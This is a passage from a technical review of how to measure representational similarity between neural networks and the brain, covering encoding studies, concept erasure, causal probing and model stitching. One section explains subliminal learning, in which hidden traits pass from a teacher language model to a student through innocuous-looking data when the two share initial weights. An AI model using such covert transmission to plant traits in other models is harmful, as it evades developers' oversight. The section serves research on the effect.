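Brain alignment raises the same question about causes, but researchers can vary only the model because they can't retrain the human participants.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 vision models with recordings from the human visual system. Existing models usually differ from each other in several ways, so the researchers looked for sets of models that differed in only one. To isolate the effect of language, for example, they compared models trained on images alone with models of the same architecture trained on the same images with captions.

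Architecture had little effect on how well models predicted brain activity. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, did about as well as transformers. Purely visual training also did about as well as training with captions. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Comparing matched sets of models gives stronger evidence than a correlation across all 224, but the researchers mostly selected models that others had trained, so models within a matched set could still differ in unrecorded details of their training.

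The small effect of architecture may also be partly due to the method. Conwell and colleagues found that models with clearly different representations could predict the brain equally well, and they suspect that the standard methods are too flexible. A linear map can stretch or shrink any direction in a layer, so it can hide differences that RSA would detect. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer another explanation. They found that networks with different architectures, tasks and training data share a set of dimensions, and that these are the dimensions most aligned with the brain. Keeping fewer than ten of them per network barely reduced its similarity to the brain. If nearly every trained network learns those dimensions, changing the architecture would hardly affect the score. However, they compared finished networks, so their result does not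 establish what causes the shared dimensions.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, varying its size, the length of training and the type of image. They then fitted linear maps from each model's activations to brain recordings of people who had viewed photographs, using functional MRI scans of eight people and magnetic recordings (MEG) of four. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity on held-out images.

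For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the average score across the brain rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of training. The match with early visual areas developed first, and the match with prefrontal areas took much longer. Across brain regions, the time taken to reach half the final score correlated with distance from the primary visual cortex at 0.91. All these scores came from the same network, so differences in architecture or starting weights cannot explain the change in scores during training.

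Size had a smaller effect. Four models trained on the same 1.7 billion images gave these averages:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Encoding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 12 | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 12 | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 24 | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 32 | 0.107 |

A fifty-fold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.011, with most of the gain in higher brain areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.09 would break this trend if the scores were comparable, but the averages may cover different parts of the brain. The larger models also have wider layers, which give the linear map more features, so some of the gain could come from the measurement.

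Raugel and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the differences between model sizes. They say they use a two-sided Wilcoxon test for comparisons across participants, but with eight participants that test cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. The reported value must therefore have been calculated over something else, such as brain locations. Each model size was trained only once, and testing more participants or brain locations cannot replace repeated training runs. The scores rise steadily over four sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but a second Base model trained with a new seed might still score closer to Large than to the first Base model.

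The test of image type is the most tightly controlled. Three copies of the Large model trained for the same number of steps on 10 million images each, one on everyday scenes, one on microscope images of cells, and one on satellite images of the Earth. Image type affected every measure of brain similarity, and the copy trained on everyday scenes matched the brain best. This agrees with Conwell and colleagues' finding about training images. But the participants also looked at everyday scenes. A model that has seen only cells may represent a photograph of a kitchen poorly, and it would then match the brain poorly whatever general principles it has learned. Showing people satellite images during the scans would help separate brain-like vision from familiarity with the test pictures.

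Raugel and colleagues conclude that model size, length of training and image type act both independently and in combination. Their design supports this for size and length of training, because they followed models of several sizes over time. They varied image type at only one size, so they could not test whether it matters more for larger models. Their comparison of 10 million everyday images with 1.7 billion is also slightly confounded, because the batch size (the number of images a model processes at each step) was 2,048 in one case and 4,096 in the other.

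### Training models to resist attacks

Researchers can also vary the training objective. Ciernik and colleagues found that the objective affects how far similarity rankings carry over from one image dataset to another. A more direct way to vary it is to train networks to resist adversarial attacks. According to the modified universality hypothesis, networks trained this way should become alike even if their architectures differ. One possible reason is that such training stops networks from relying on the many fragile cues available, which leaves them fewer ways to solve the task.

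*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) confirms part of this. On ImageNet, more robust models had more similar representations across a wider range of measures than earlier work had used, though some measures gave lower absolute similarity. The result did not hold when the researchers changed the training dataset, so robustness may make models alike only when they are trained on certain datasets.

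The models' predictions also remained different at high robustness. They became more similar when the researchers retrained only the classifiers on top of the robust networks. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the last step, where each network turns its representation into a label.

### Starting weights and subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case in which shared starting weights determine what one model can learn from another, although most training experiments treat those weights as noise and average over them. They told the language model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls over 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training,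 even though the training data contained no mention of animals.

The trait usually did not pass between models of different kinds. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not transmit it to Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights, could pass traits to each other. Shared starting weights could explain this pattern, but the models also differ in architecture and training data.

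A small experiment with handwritten digits isolated the cause better. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher network three extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained it to classify digits with its ordinary outputs. They then trained a student network to copy only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. If the student had the same starting weights as the teacher, it classified over half of real digits correctly, even though it had never trained on a digit or a label. Students with different starting weights could not do this.

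The mathematics explains why a shared start matters. Let both models start at weights θ₀, and let the teacher take one small step Δ that reduces its loss on the trait. Let J hold the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, on whatever unrelated inputs the student will see. The teacher's outputs on these inputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

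Δ_student = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The inner product of the two movements is

Δ · Δ_student = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at right angles to it, but never against it. Since the teacher's direction reduces the loss on the trait, the student's step cannot increase that loss, as long as both steps are small.

With two weights, suppose Δ = (1, 2) in some small unit and J = (1, −0.2). The outputs differ by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the student moves in the direction (0.6, −0.12). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from Δ's, but the inner product with Δ is still positive, at 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. If the student had started from different weights from the teacher, the difference in outputs would also reflect the different starts, and the same weight might have a different function in each network, so the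 guarantee would no longer hold. The theorem covers only small steps, so it is at best a partial account of language models that train for thousands of steps.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) later traced the trait's passage through text to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss mostly stopped the transfer. Paraphrasing the prompts usually did too, which suggests that the effect is fragile in practice.

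*Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (Okatan, Akbaş et al., 2025) compared students that shared the teacher's random seed with students that did not. A hidden trait leaked about twice as strongly to the same-seed students, although the others also had a CKA, a measure of overall similarity, above 0.9 with the teacher. Transfer depended on whether the student and teacher matched along the particular directions that carried the trait, so overall similarity was a poor guide to how much would leak.

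Subliminal learning depends on the combination of the data and the starting weights. The owl lists had little effect on a model with unrelated weights, and shared weights have no effect without the lists, so the resulting likeness can't be divided into a percentage due to each. Anyone comparing downloaded models therefore also has reason to find out which ones share an ancestor, by testing for it if the developers have not disclosed it.

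### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

Researchers can train a small classifier dozens of times but can rarely do this with a frontier language model, so most of the clean evidence comes from small models, while interest in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis centres on large ones. The calculation with averages suggests that training on the same examples should matter less as datasets grow. The weaker trends for text generation in the Duke study are consistent with this, but the text generation models also differ from the classifiers in task and architecture, so size may not be the reason.

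Small models may also be alike for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a group of similar vision models that had the lowest capacity in the pool. It proposes "capacity-forced convergence", in which models with too little capacity to develop their own peculiarities rely on the broad categories that any competent classifier learns. When the test images showed only breeds of dog, broad categories no longer helped, and differences between architectures emerged. The paper arrived at this explanation after selecting the models and did not test it by varying capacity alone. If the explanation is right, architecture could look unimportant in experiments on small models but matter more in larger ones.

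Huh and colleagues reported the opposite trend, that more capable models are more alike. Both patterns could hold if small models share broad categories and large ones share finer distinctions. The trend would then depend on the test images and the similarity score. For instance, in a comparison of video and language models, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that calibrated neighbour similarity rose with scale while calibrated global similarity showed no systematic trend.

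A more direct test would repeat the Duke experiment at several model and dataset sizes, with several seeds at each, and estimate how the effect of overlap changes. If the effect shrank steadily from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, that would give some basis for predicting a small effect at 100 billion. A single experiment at 10 million parameters cannot show such a trend, however well controlled it is.

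## Which properties of the input account for a similarity?

Training two models on the same images can make their representations similar, but a similarity score doesn't show whether the similarity comes from colour, shape or background. To find out, researchers either change the inputs and recompute the score, or keep the inputs and delete information about one property from the representations.

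### Changing the sentences

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans of ten people who had read 627 sentences. The researchers fitted a linear map from GPT2-xl's representations of the sentences to the brain activity, then altered held-out sentences before giving them to the model. The people had read only the intact versions, so any change in how well the map predicted their brain activity came from the model's representations.

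| What the model received | Correlation with brain activity | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 | |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| The words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| Only the nouns | 0.21 | 42% |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |
| Only function words, such as "in" and "that" | 0.06 | 83% |
| A random sentence | 0.01 | 98% |

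Kauf and colleagues conclude that the similarity depends mainly on word meanings and much less on syntax. The evidence is clearer for word order than for syntax in general. GPT2-xl may infer roughly how "beekeeper", "plants" and "pollen" relate whatever order they appear in, so its representation of a scrambled sentence could still contain some syntax.

A score can also drop because the map was not fitted on representations of scrambled text. Kauf and colleagues therefore refitted the map on altered sentences. The scores changed, but their pattern across conditions stayed largely the same.

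A more serious worry is that the results may reflect the leak between neighbouring sentences that Feghhi and colleagues found in the same recordings, because Kauf and colleagues also divided passages between the fitting set and the test set. Replacing a sentence with another from the same passage lowered the score by only 13%, which is consistent with a leak. But about 54% of the test sentences in that condition had stayed in place, because the test set often contained only one sentence from a passage. The main pattern held with a different split, in which only 17% stayed in place. Scrambling the words within a sentence leaves the passage's topic intact, so the small drop in score from scrambling needs to be checked with whole passages held out.

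### Inputs that hide a difference, and inputs that expose it

In natural images, many properties vary together. Light bulbs and balloons are both glossy and round, and dogs are neither. A system that responds only to gloss and a system that responds only to shape would both place the bulb near the balloon and far from the dog, and RSA would score the two systems as similar.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), and they built an extreme case of it. They trained an image network on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added a single pixel to every image, in a position that depended on the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the first network's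 distances between categories.

A second network, trained on the marked images, relied on the pixel alone. It classified marked images perfectly and did little better than chance on unmarked ones. Yet its RSA score with the first network on marked images was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances.

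Dujmović and colleagues then did the same with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. They used a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' similarity matrix as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

Ordinary datasets don't have a brain's similarity matrix copied into their images, so these experiments show that mimicry is possible but not that it is common. Dujmović and colleagues argue that mimicry is at least plausible in ordinary datasets because categories form hierarchies. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so systems that use different properties may produce roughly the same similarity matrix. A later workshop version, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*,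 adds that networks with high RSA scores fail to account for most vision experiments in psychology, as one would expect if some of the scores were due to mimicry.

Testing a system on inputs that break the link between two properties can reveal which one it relies on. When the researchers in the pixel experiment tested the networks on unmarked images, the RSA score fell sharply.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for such inputs automatically. Their study concerns functional similarity, because it compares the probabilities models give to sentences with people's judgments. They asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. Nine models, ranging from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2, predicted the choices about equally well on random pairs of sentences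 from Reddit.

Golan and colleagues then selected pairs on which two models disagreed. GPT-2, for example, gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, scored the sentence about rust higher, and all ten people who saw the pair chose it too. On pairs like these, the models clearly differed in how well they predicted people's choices, and GPT-2 did better than every model except RoBERTa. The differences were larger still on pairs that the researchers made by replacing words one at a time.

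The accuracies on these pairs are relative. Exactly one of the two models agrees with each person's choice, so their accuracies on a pair add up to 100%. A model that scores 40% did worse than the models it was compared with, but it might still be right about most ordinary sentences.

### Deleting a property from the representations

Some properties are hard to change alone. A sentence with a deeper syntax tree, for instance, usually has different words as well. Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, left the text as it was and removed properties from the model's representations instead. They used brain scans of 18 people listening to a story and worked in five steps:

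1. Record BERT's vector for each of the story's 8,267 words at each of its 12 layers. For one layer, these vectors form the rows of a matrix W.
2. Label every word with a number for the property, such as 0 for the present tense and 1 for the past. The labels form a column T.
3. Predict the vectors from the labels by ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients small by adding a penalty of strength λ:

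   θ̂ = argmin ‖W − Tθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²

4. Keep what the labels do not predict, R = W − Tθ̂.
5. Fit a new linear map from R to the brain activity, and compare its accuracy on held-out data with that of the map from W.

Suppose one neuron has the values 4 and 6 for two singular words, and 7 and 13 for two plural words. Without a penalty, the regression predicts the group averages, 5 and 10. The residuals are −1 and 1 for the singular words and −3 and 3 for the plural ones. The residuals average zero in both groups, so the best straight-line prediction of grammatical number from them is flat.

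Oota and colleagues checked the removal with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from the vectors. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over the 12 layers, in per cent.

| Property | Before removal | After removal | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 71.8 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 76.8 | 41.8 | 50.4 |
| Top constituents (the sentence's main phrases) | 78.7 | 46.3 | 53.6 |
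| Tense | 87.7 | 46.4 | 66.3 |
| Number of the subject | 94.6 | 51.7 | 83.2 |
| Number of the object | 94.3 | 50.2 | 80.8 |

Five of the six probes ended below chance. The chance level for number is presumably so high because one class is much more common than the other, and a probe with no information could reach it by always predicting that class. Accuracy far below chance is therefore a sign that the probe no longer suits the altered vectors, but it does not prove that they contain no information about the property.

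Removing any one of the six properties significantly reduced brain alignment, especially in the middle and late layers. A good deal of alignment remained even after all six were removed, so the model and the brain must also share something else.

Brain alignment peaks in BERT's middle layers, and Oota and colleagues tested which property accounts for the peak. For each property, they correlated the drop in probe accuracy with the drop in alignment across layers. For the whole brain, the correlation was 0.45 for top constituents and 0.44 for tree depth, which are both syntactic properties, and 0.22 to 0.26 for the other four properties. They conclude that syntax is most responsible for the trend across layers. This evidence is fairly weak, because a single correlation over 12 layers needs to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, although averaging over people or brain locations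 may make these estimates steadier.

The conclusion is also consistent with the findings of Kauf and colleagues, who measured how much of the score depends on syntax and how much on word meaning. Oota and colleagues asked a different question, which was what makes the score rise and fall between layers, and their six properties did not include word meaning.

### Null-space projection and LEACE

Oota and colleagues also tried iterative null-space projection (INLP), an older removal method, and found similar probe results. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains another classifier on what is left. It repeats this until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

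The repetition can also remove unrelated information. Suppose s is −1 for singular words and +1 for plural ones, and t is some unrelated value that averages zero. Neuron 1 computes t + s and neuron 2 computes t. A classifier can recover s exactly by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1. Projection removes that difference and leaves both neurons at their average, t + s/2. Grammatical number is still partly readable, so INLP trains a second classifier and removes the one remaining direction, which erases t along with grammatical number.

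*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) erases a concept with a formula instead of repeated steps. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output for the class's average vector. If the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are, replacing a class's varied outputs with their average cannot increase the expected loss. When all the classes share an average vector, this replacement gives every input the same output, so a constant guess does at least as well as any linear classifier.

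Many transformations make the class averages equal. LEACE is the affine one (a linear map plus a constant) that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. W rescales the space so that activity varies equally in every direction (it no longer denotes the matrix of word vectors). P picks out the directions in which the class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the two-neuron example, LEACE turns (t + s, t) into (t, t), which removes the number, s, and keeps t.

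LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions to erase a property with k classes. It removed 17 to erase part of speech, which had 18 classes, from BERT. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common class.

Like LEACE, an unpenalised regression with a separate column for each class makes the class averages equal, but it needs the label of every word it alters, whereas LEACE needs labels only for fitting. Oota and colleagues used one numeric column per property, which removes only a straight-line trend, so the middle class of a three-class property such as sentence length could keep a different average.

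### Newer work on brain alignment

Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026), in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, applied the method, previously used on stories, to conversation. Seven Japanese speakers talked with a partner while in a scanner, and three language models tuned for Japanese processed the transcripts. The researchers used concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in sequence so that each layer receives vectors from which the property has already been removed.

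In a middle layer of Llama-3.1, erasing word identity lowered alignment by 42% when people spoke and by 34% when they listened. Erasing parts of speech or dialogue acts (what an utterance is for, such as asking or agreeing) lowered it by 26% to 31%, and erasing the number of phrases lowered it by about 8% in both cases. Erasing word identity also had the largest effect in the other layers reported, which agrees with Kauf and colleagues.

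The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the label sets ranged from 6 to 1,000 columns and LEACE can remove up to one direction per column. The set for words is probably among the largest, so erasing it may have a larger effect for that reason alone. The main results include no control that removes the same number of random directions.

Nakagi and colleagues also point out that the properties overlap. For example, an utterance that only signals attention tends to be short. To separate the properties, they removed them cumulatively, starting with the simplest, and measured what each one added. By this measure, the number of phrases contributed most in the primary auditory cortex of five participants, and words contributed most in the angular gyrus of all seven.

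*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) applies removal to individual aspects of meaning, using brain recordings from seven people listening to stories. It tests each map on a story that was not used to fit it, which avoids the leak between neighbouring sentences.

Other researchers look for the explanation in the representation as a whole. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) tests whether alignment depends on the richness of a layer's features, measured by the number of dimensions its activity occupies, or on how well the layer predicts the next word. Nakagi and colleagues describe the number of dimensions as one of the strongest known correlates of alignment, and in their own data it rose and fell with alignment across layers. Nobody experimentally varied the number of dimensions in these comparisons,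 so a layer's depth in the network could affect both that number and alignment.

### Does the deleted property explain the drop?

Linear removal can leave non-linear traces. In the earlier example, the residuals were −1 and 1 for singular words and −3 and 3 for plural ones, so a classifier that ignores the sign can still identify every plural. This matters little for most studies of brain alignment, because they use linear maps, which cannot use such a trace either. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), 22 of 25 recent studies used a linear map. The traces matter much more when the altered vectors go back into a network with non-linear layers.

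The guarantee for linear classifiers also has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one class above another when their averages are equal. If three singular words score −1, −1 and 2 and three plural words all score 0, both averages are zero, but a randomly chosen plural word outranks a randomly chosen singular one two-thirds of the time. Averages can also be equal overall but differ within subgroups, for instance if plural words score higher than singular ones in the past tense and lower in the present.

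Correlated properties are a bigger problem for the brain studies. Suppose a layer and a brain area both encode only property V, and the researcher deletes property Z, whose correlation with V is r. If both properties have a variance of 1, the residual is V − rZ, and its correlation with V is √(1 − r²). When r is 0.8, brain alignment falls by 40%, although neither the layer nor the brain area encodes Z separately.

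The probe tests by Oota and colleagues had a similar problem, because the number of the subject and the number of the object were highly correlated in their story. Deleting either one reduced the accuracy of the probe for the other to 71%. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest larger datasets. More text would weaken accidental correlations, but not those that are part of the language, such as the one between long sentences and deep syntax trees. For these, researchers need texts written to separate the two properties.

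Removing any property from the vectors also does some damage, whatever the property is. As a control, Oota and colleagues gave each word a random label and removed what the labels predicted, and alignment did not change significantly. But random labels predict almost nothing about the vectors. With 8,267 words, the regression would remove roughly one part in 8,000 of the variance, so this control could hardly have shown how much damage a large removal does. The real labels, except those for sentence length, also stay constant throughout a sentence, and brain signals change slowly too. Shuffling the labels among whole sentences would be a fairer control because the shuffled labels would still change slowly.

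*LEACE* compares erasure with the removal of a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Even this control may be too weak, because 17 random directions out of 768 contain 2.2% of the variance on average, and the 17 directions that separate parts of speech may contain far more. The best control would match both the number of dimensions and the variance removed.

### What the score depends on and what the model uses

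Deleting a property from stored vectors leaves the model and the brain unchanged, so it shows whether the alignment score depends on that property but not whether the model uses it to produce its output. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activity while the model runs. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to do this by removing a property from a layer, running the later layers on the altered vectors, and measuring how the model's predictions change.

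*LEACE* applies this to parts of speech. In BERT, removing them from a single layer did the most harm in layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers. The layer where a property is easiest to read is therefore not always the layer where it matters most. Scrubbing parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older and less precise method of erasure raised it to 3.24, so the choice of method greatly affected how important parts of speech appeared to be.

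The same concern applies to earlier results with INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared removal methods on three properties. For two of them, random projections harmed the model's main task more than INLP did, so the harm from INLP was not evidence that the model needed the property. This did not happen with LEACE or with mean projection, a simpler method that also makes the class averages equal. Giving the correct labels back to the model also restored performance better after these two methods than after INLP, as expected if the missing property had caused the harm.

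Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the quality of the interventions themselves. They had BERT choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", and intervened on the number of the subject, "boy". *Completeness* is how fully an intervention has its intended effect on that property, and *selectivity* is how little it disturbs another, here the number of the nearby noun "keys". *Reliability* combines the two:

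reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Separately trained probes supplied the measurements. The table gives four of the six methods, each at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer.

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
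| AlterRep | Switches number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches number, non-linearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each vector to the opposite side of the boundary between singular and plural, so the difference between their results comes from replacing the property instead of removing it.

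Part of the gap may come from the definition of completeness. For the removal of a two-valued property it is

completeness = 1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the probability that the probe gives to "singular". A probe that answered "singular" with full confidence for every erased vector would yield a completeness of 0, even though its answers contained no information about the original words. Low completeness therefore does not prove that the property survived. Canby and colleagues themselves suspect that removal scores badly because the probes never saw erased vectors in training. They did not test LEACE.

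Their explanation points to a problem with amnesic probing, whatever the method of removal. No English sentence has a subject like "boy" with its number deleted, so the later layers of BERT have never received such a vector. If the model then makes mistakes, the cause may be the unfamiliar vector rather than the missing property. Switching "boy" to "boys", by contrast, produces a real sentence, and a researcher can record the model's activity on that sentence and swap it in.

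## Can one model's activity replace another's?

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a network's activity on one input with activity recorded on another, as with "boy" and "boys". A similar swap can compare two models. If model B still works when activity from model A replaces its own, the two models share something that B's behaviour depends on. RSA and CKA can't establish this, because neither involves running B's later layers. The two models' neurons don't correspond, though, so the researcher first has to learn a translation between them.

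### Model stitching

The simplest approach is *model stitching*, which Almudévar and Ortega used to measure functional similarity. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Cut both trained models at the same layer. Keep the first part of A (the sender) and the last part of B (the receiver), and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a small trainable layer s, the stitch, between them:

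   stitched(x) = B_late( s( A_early(x) ) )

3. Train only s, using the task's training examples.
4. Compare the stitched model's test accuracy with B's own. If it is at least as high, A and B count as compatible at that layer.

The stitch has to be simple, usually a linear map plus a constant, because a deep network in its place could learn the task by itself. In image networks it is typically a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image.

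Stitching ignores some differences that RSA detects. The two cat-and-dog networks that differ by the matrix G stitch together perfectly, because s can learn G⁻¹. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) does, however, derive an upper limit on the stitched model's error from kernel alignment, a family of scores that includes CKA. It also suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much of the success comes from training the stitch.

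An early result raised doubts about whether a successful stitch shows that two layers are similar. *Model Stitching* (2022) found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the stitch connected a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. A late layer's activity already mostly separates images by class, so it should be very different from an early layer's.

### Colours for shapes, and noise for pictures

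Smith and colleagues built cases in which they knew the sender and receiver used different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, always using the same colour for a given digit. The receiver had trained on digits with random background colours, which made it rely on shape. One sender had trained on plain colours with no digits. On images where colour and digit agreed, the stitched model was more accurate than the receiver alone.

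Some information about shape might still have leaked through the sender, so the researchers trained and tested a stitch on plain colours only, connecting the colour network to one that had seen only grey digits. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. They also drew ten random vectors, one per class, added noise to make 6,000 examples of each, and found that even these could be stitched into the shape network with full compatibility.

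Linear algebra suggests why. If the ten class averages are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, including points that the receiver classifies as ten different digits. Training on the labels can find such a map whether the classes differ by colour, shape or a random draw. The stitch mainly requires well-separated clusters, and its accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added enough noise to make the clusters overlap.

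They repeated the test on harder data with ResNet-50 networks. "Stylized" is a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer predicts the class, so a network has to use shape. The table gives accuracy in per cent for stitches at four depths.

| Sender to receiver | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
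| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes to birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random clusters to ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The birdsong result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the stitch beat the receiver only when placed immediately before the classifier, where the receiver contributes a single linear layer. The random clusters are harder to dismiss because they succeeded from the third block onwards. Failed stitches are also hard to interpret. The Stylized network may lack something the ImageNet network needs, or 20 rounds of training may have been too few to find a good stitch.

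Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the criticism and propose a different way to train the stitch. For each training image x, they adjust random noise into an image x′ that produces almost the same activity in the sender. If the sender uses only colour, x′ might be a red blur that matches a red picture of a zero. They train the stitch on x′, with the receiver's own output on x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the receiver also ignores everything but colour, it treats x′ like x and the stitch works as before. If the receiver relies on the digit, its output on the blur is unrelated to zero. The stitch learns to reproduce that output, and agreement on ordinary images falls.

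In tests with ResNet-18 networks, this method exposed differences between models that relied on different cues. It also showed less similarity between ordinary networks and those trained to resist adversarial attacks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. However, part of the drop in such tests may instead occur because images made from noise are unlike the images the receiver was trained on.

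### Swapping a single variable

Stitching replaces a whole layer, but an interchange intervention can replace the activity of just one component. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), an experimenter runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activity, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activity in place. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

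Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so copying the activity of individual neurons can transfer too much or too little. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) instead looks for the directions in activation space that encode the variable. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) applies DAS to networks that count. Each network receives between 1 and 20 item symbols followed by a trigger, and must produce one response per item and an end marker.

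One hypothesis is that the network works like a program with a single variable, a count that rises by one with each item and falls by one with each response. The program is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing the count in the program and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same output.

To test this, the researcher takes a target vector from one sequence and a source vector from another, and computes

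h_new = Q⁻¹( (I − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source )

Q is a rotation, and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the rotated coordinates meant to hold the count. The formula rotates both vectors, copies those coordinates from the source to the target, and rotates the result back.

Suppose a two-neuron network stores the count along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and something else along (−0.8, 0.6). These two directions are the rows of Q. A target of (3, 4) rotates to (5, 0), a count of 5. A source of (2, 11) rotates to (10, 5), a count of 10. Copying the first rotated coordinate from the source to the target gives (10, 0), and rotating back gives (6, 8). The network should now produce ten responses instead of five. Copying only the first neuron's activity would have given (2, 4), a count of 4.4.

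The researcher doesn't know Q in advance, so training adjusts Q, with the network's weights frozen, until the outputs after swaps match the program's predictions. The score, called *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), is the share of new swaps after which the network does what the program predicts. In Grant's counting tasks, a swap counts as a success only if the network gets every predictable symbol in the sequence right.

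### Model Alignment Search

Grant's own method, *Model Alignment Search* (MAS), makes the same swap between two models. Each model has its own Q, and the formula becomes

h_new = Q_i⁻¹( (I − D_i)Q_i h_target + D_j Q_j h_source )

where the target comes from model i and the source from model j. Suppose a second network keeps its count in its second neuron. Its Q then just exchanges the two neurons, so (7, 10) becomes (10, 7). Copying the 10 into the first network's target again gives (6, 8). Each Q also includes a scale factor, in case one model stores the count in larger numbers than the other.

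Training covers swaps in all four directions, from each model to the other and from each model to itself. The swaps within a model push Q to separate activity that affects behaviour from activity that doesn't. Grant reports the IIA of the worst direction, so success in one direction isn't enough. Comparing n models requires n rotations, whereas stitching them in every direction requires n(n − 1) maps. However, Grant tested only two models at a time.

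The networks learned several versions of the counting task:

| Task | Required number of responses | After five items |
|---|---|---|
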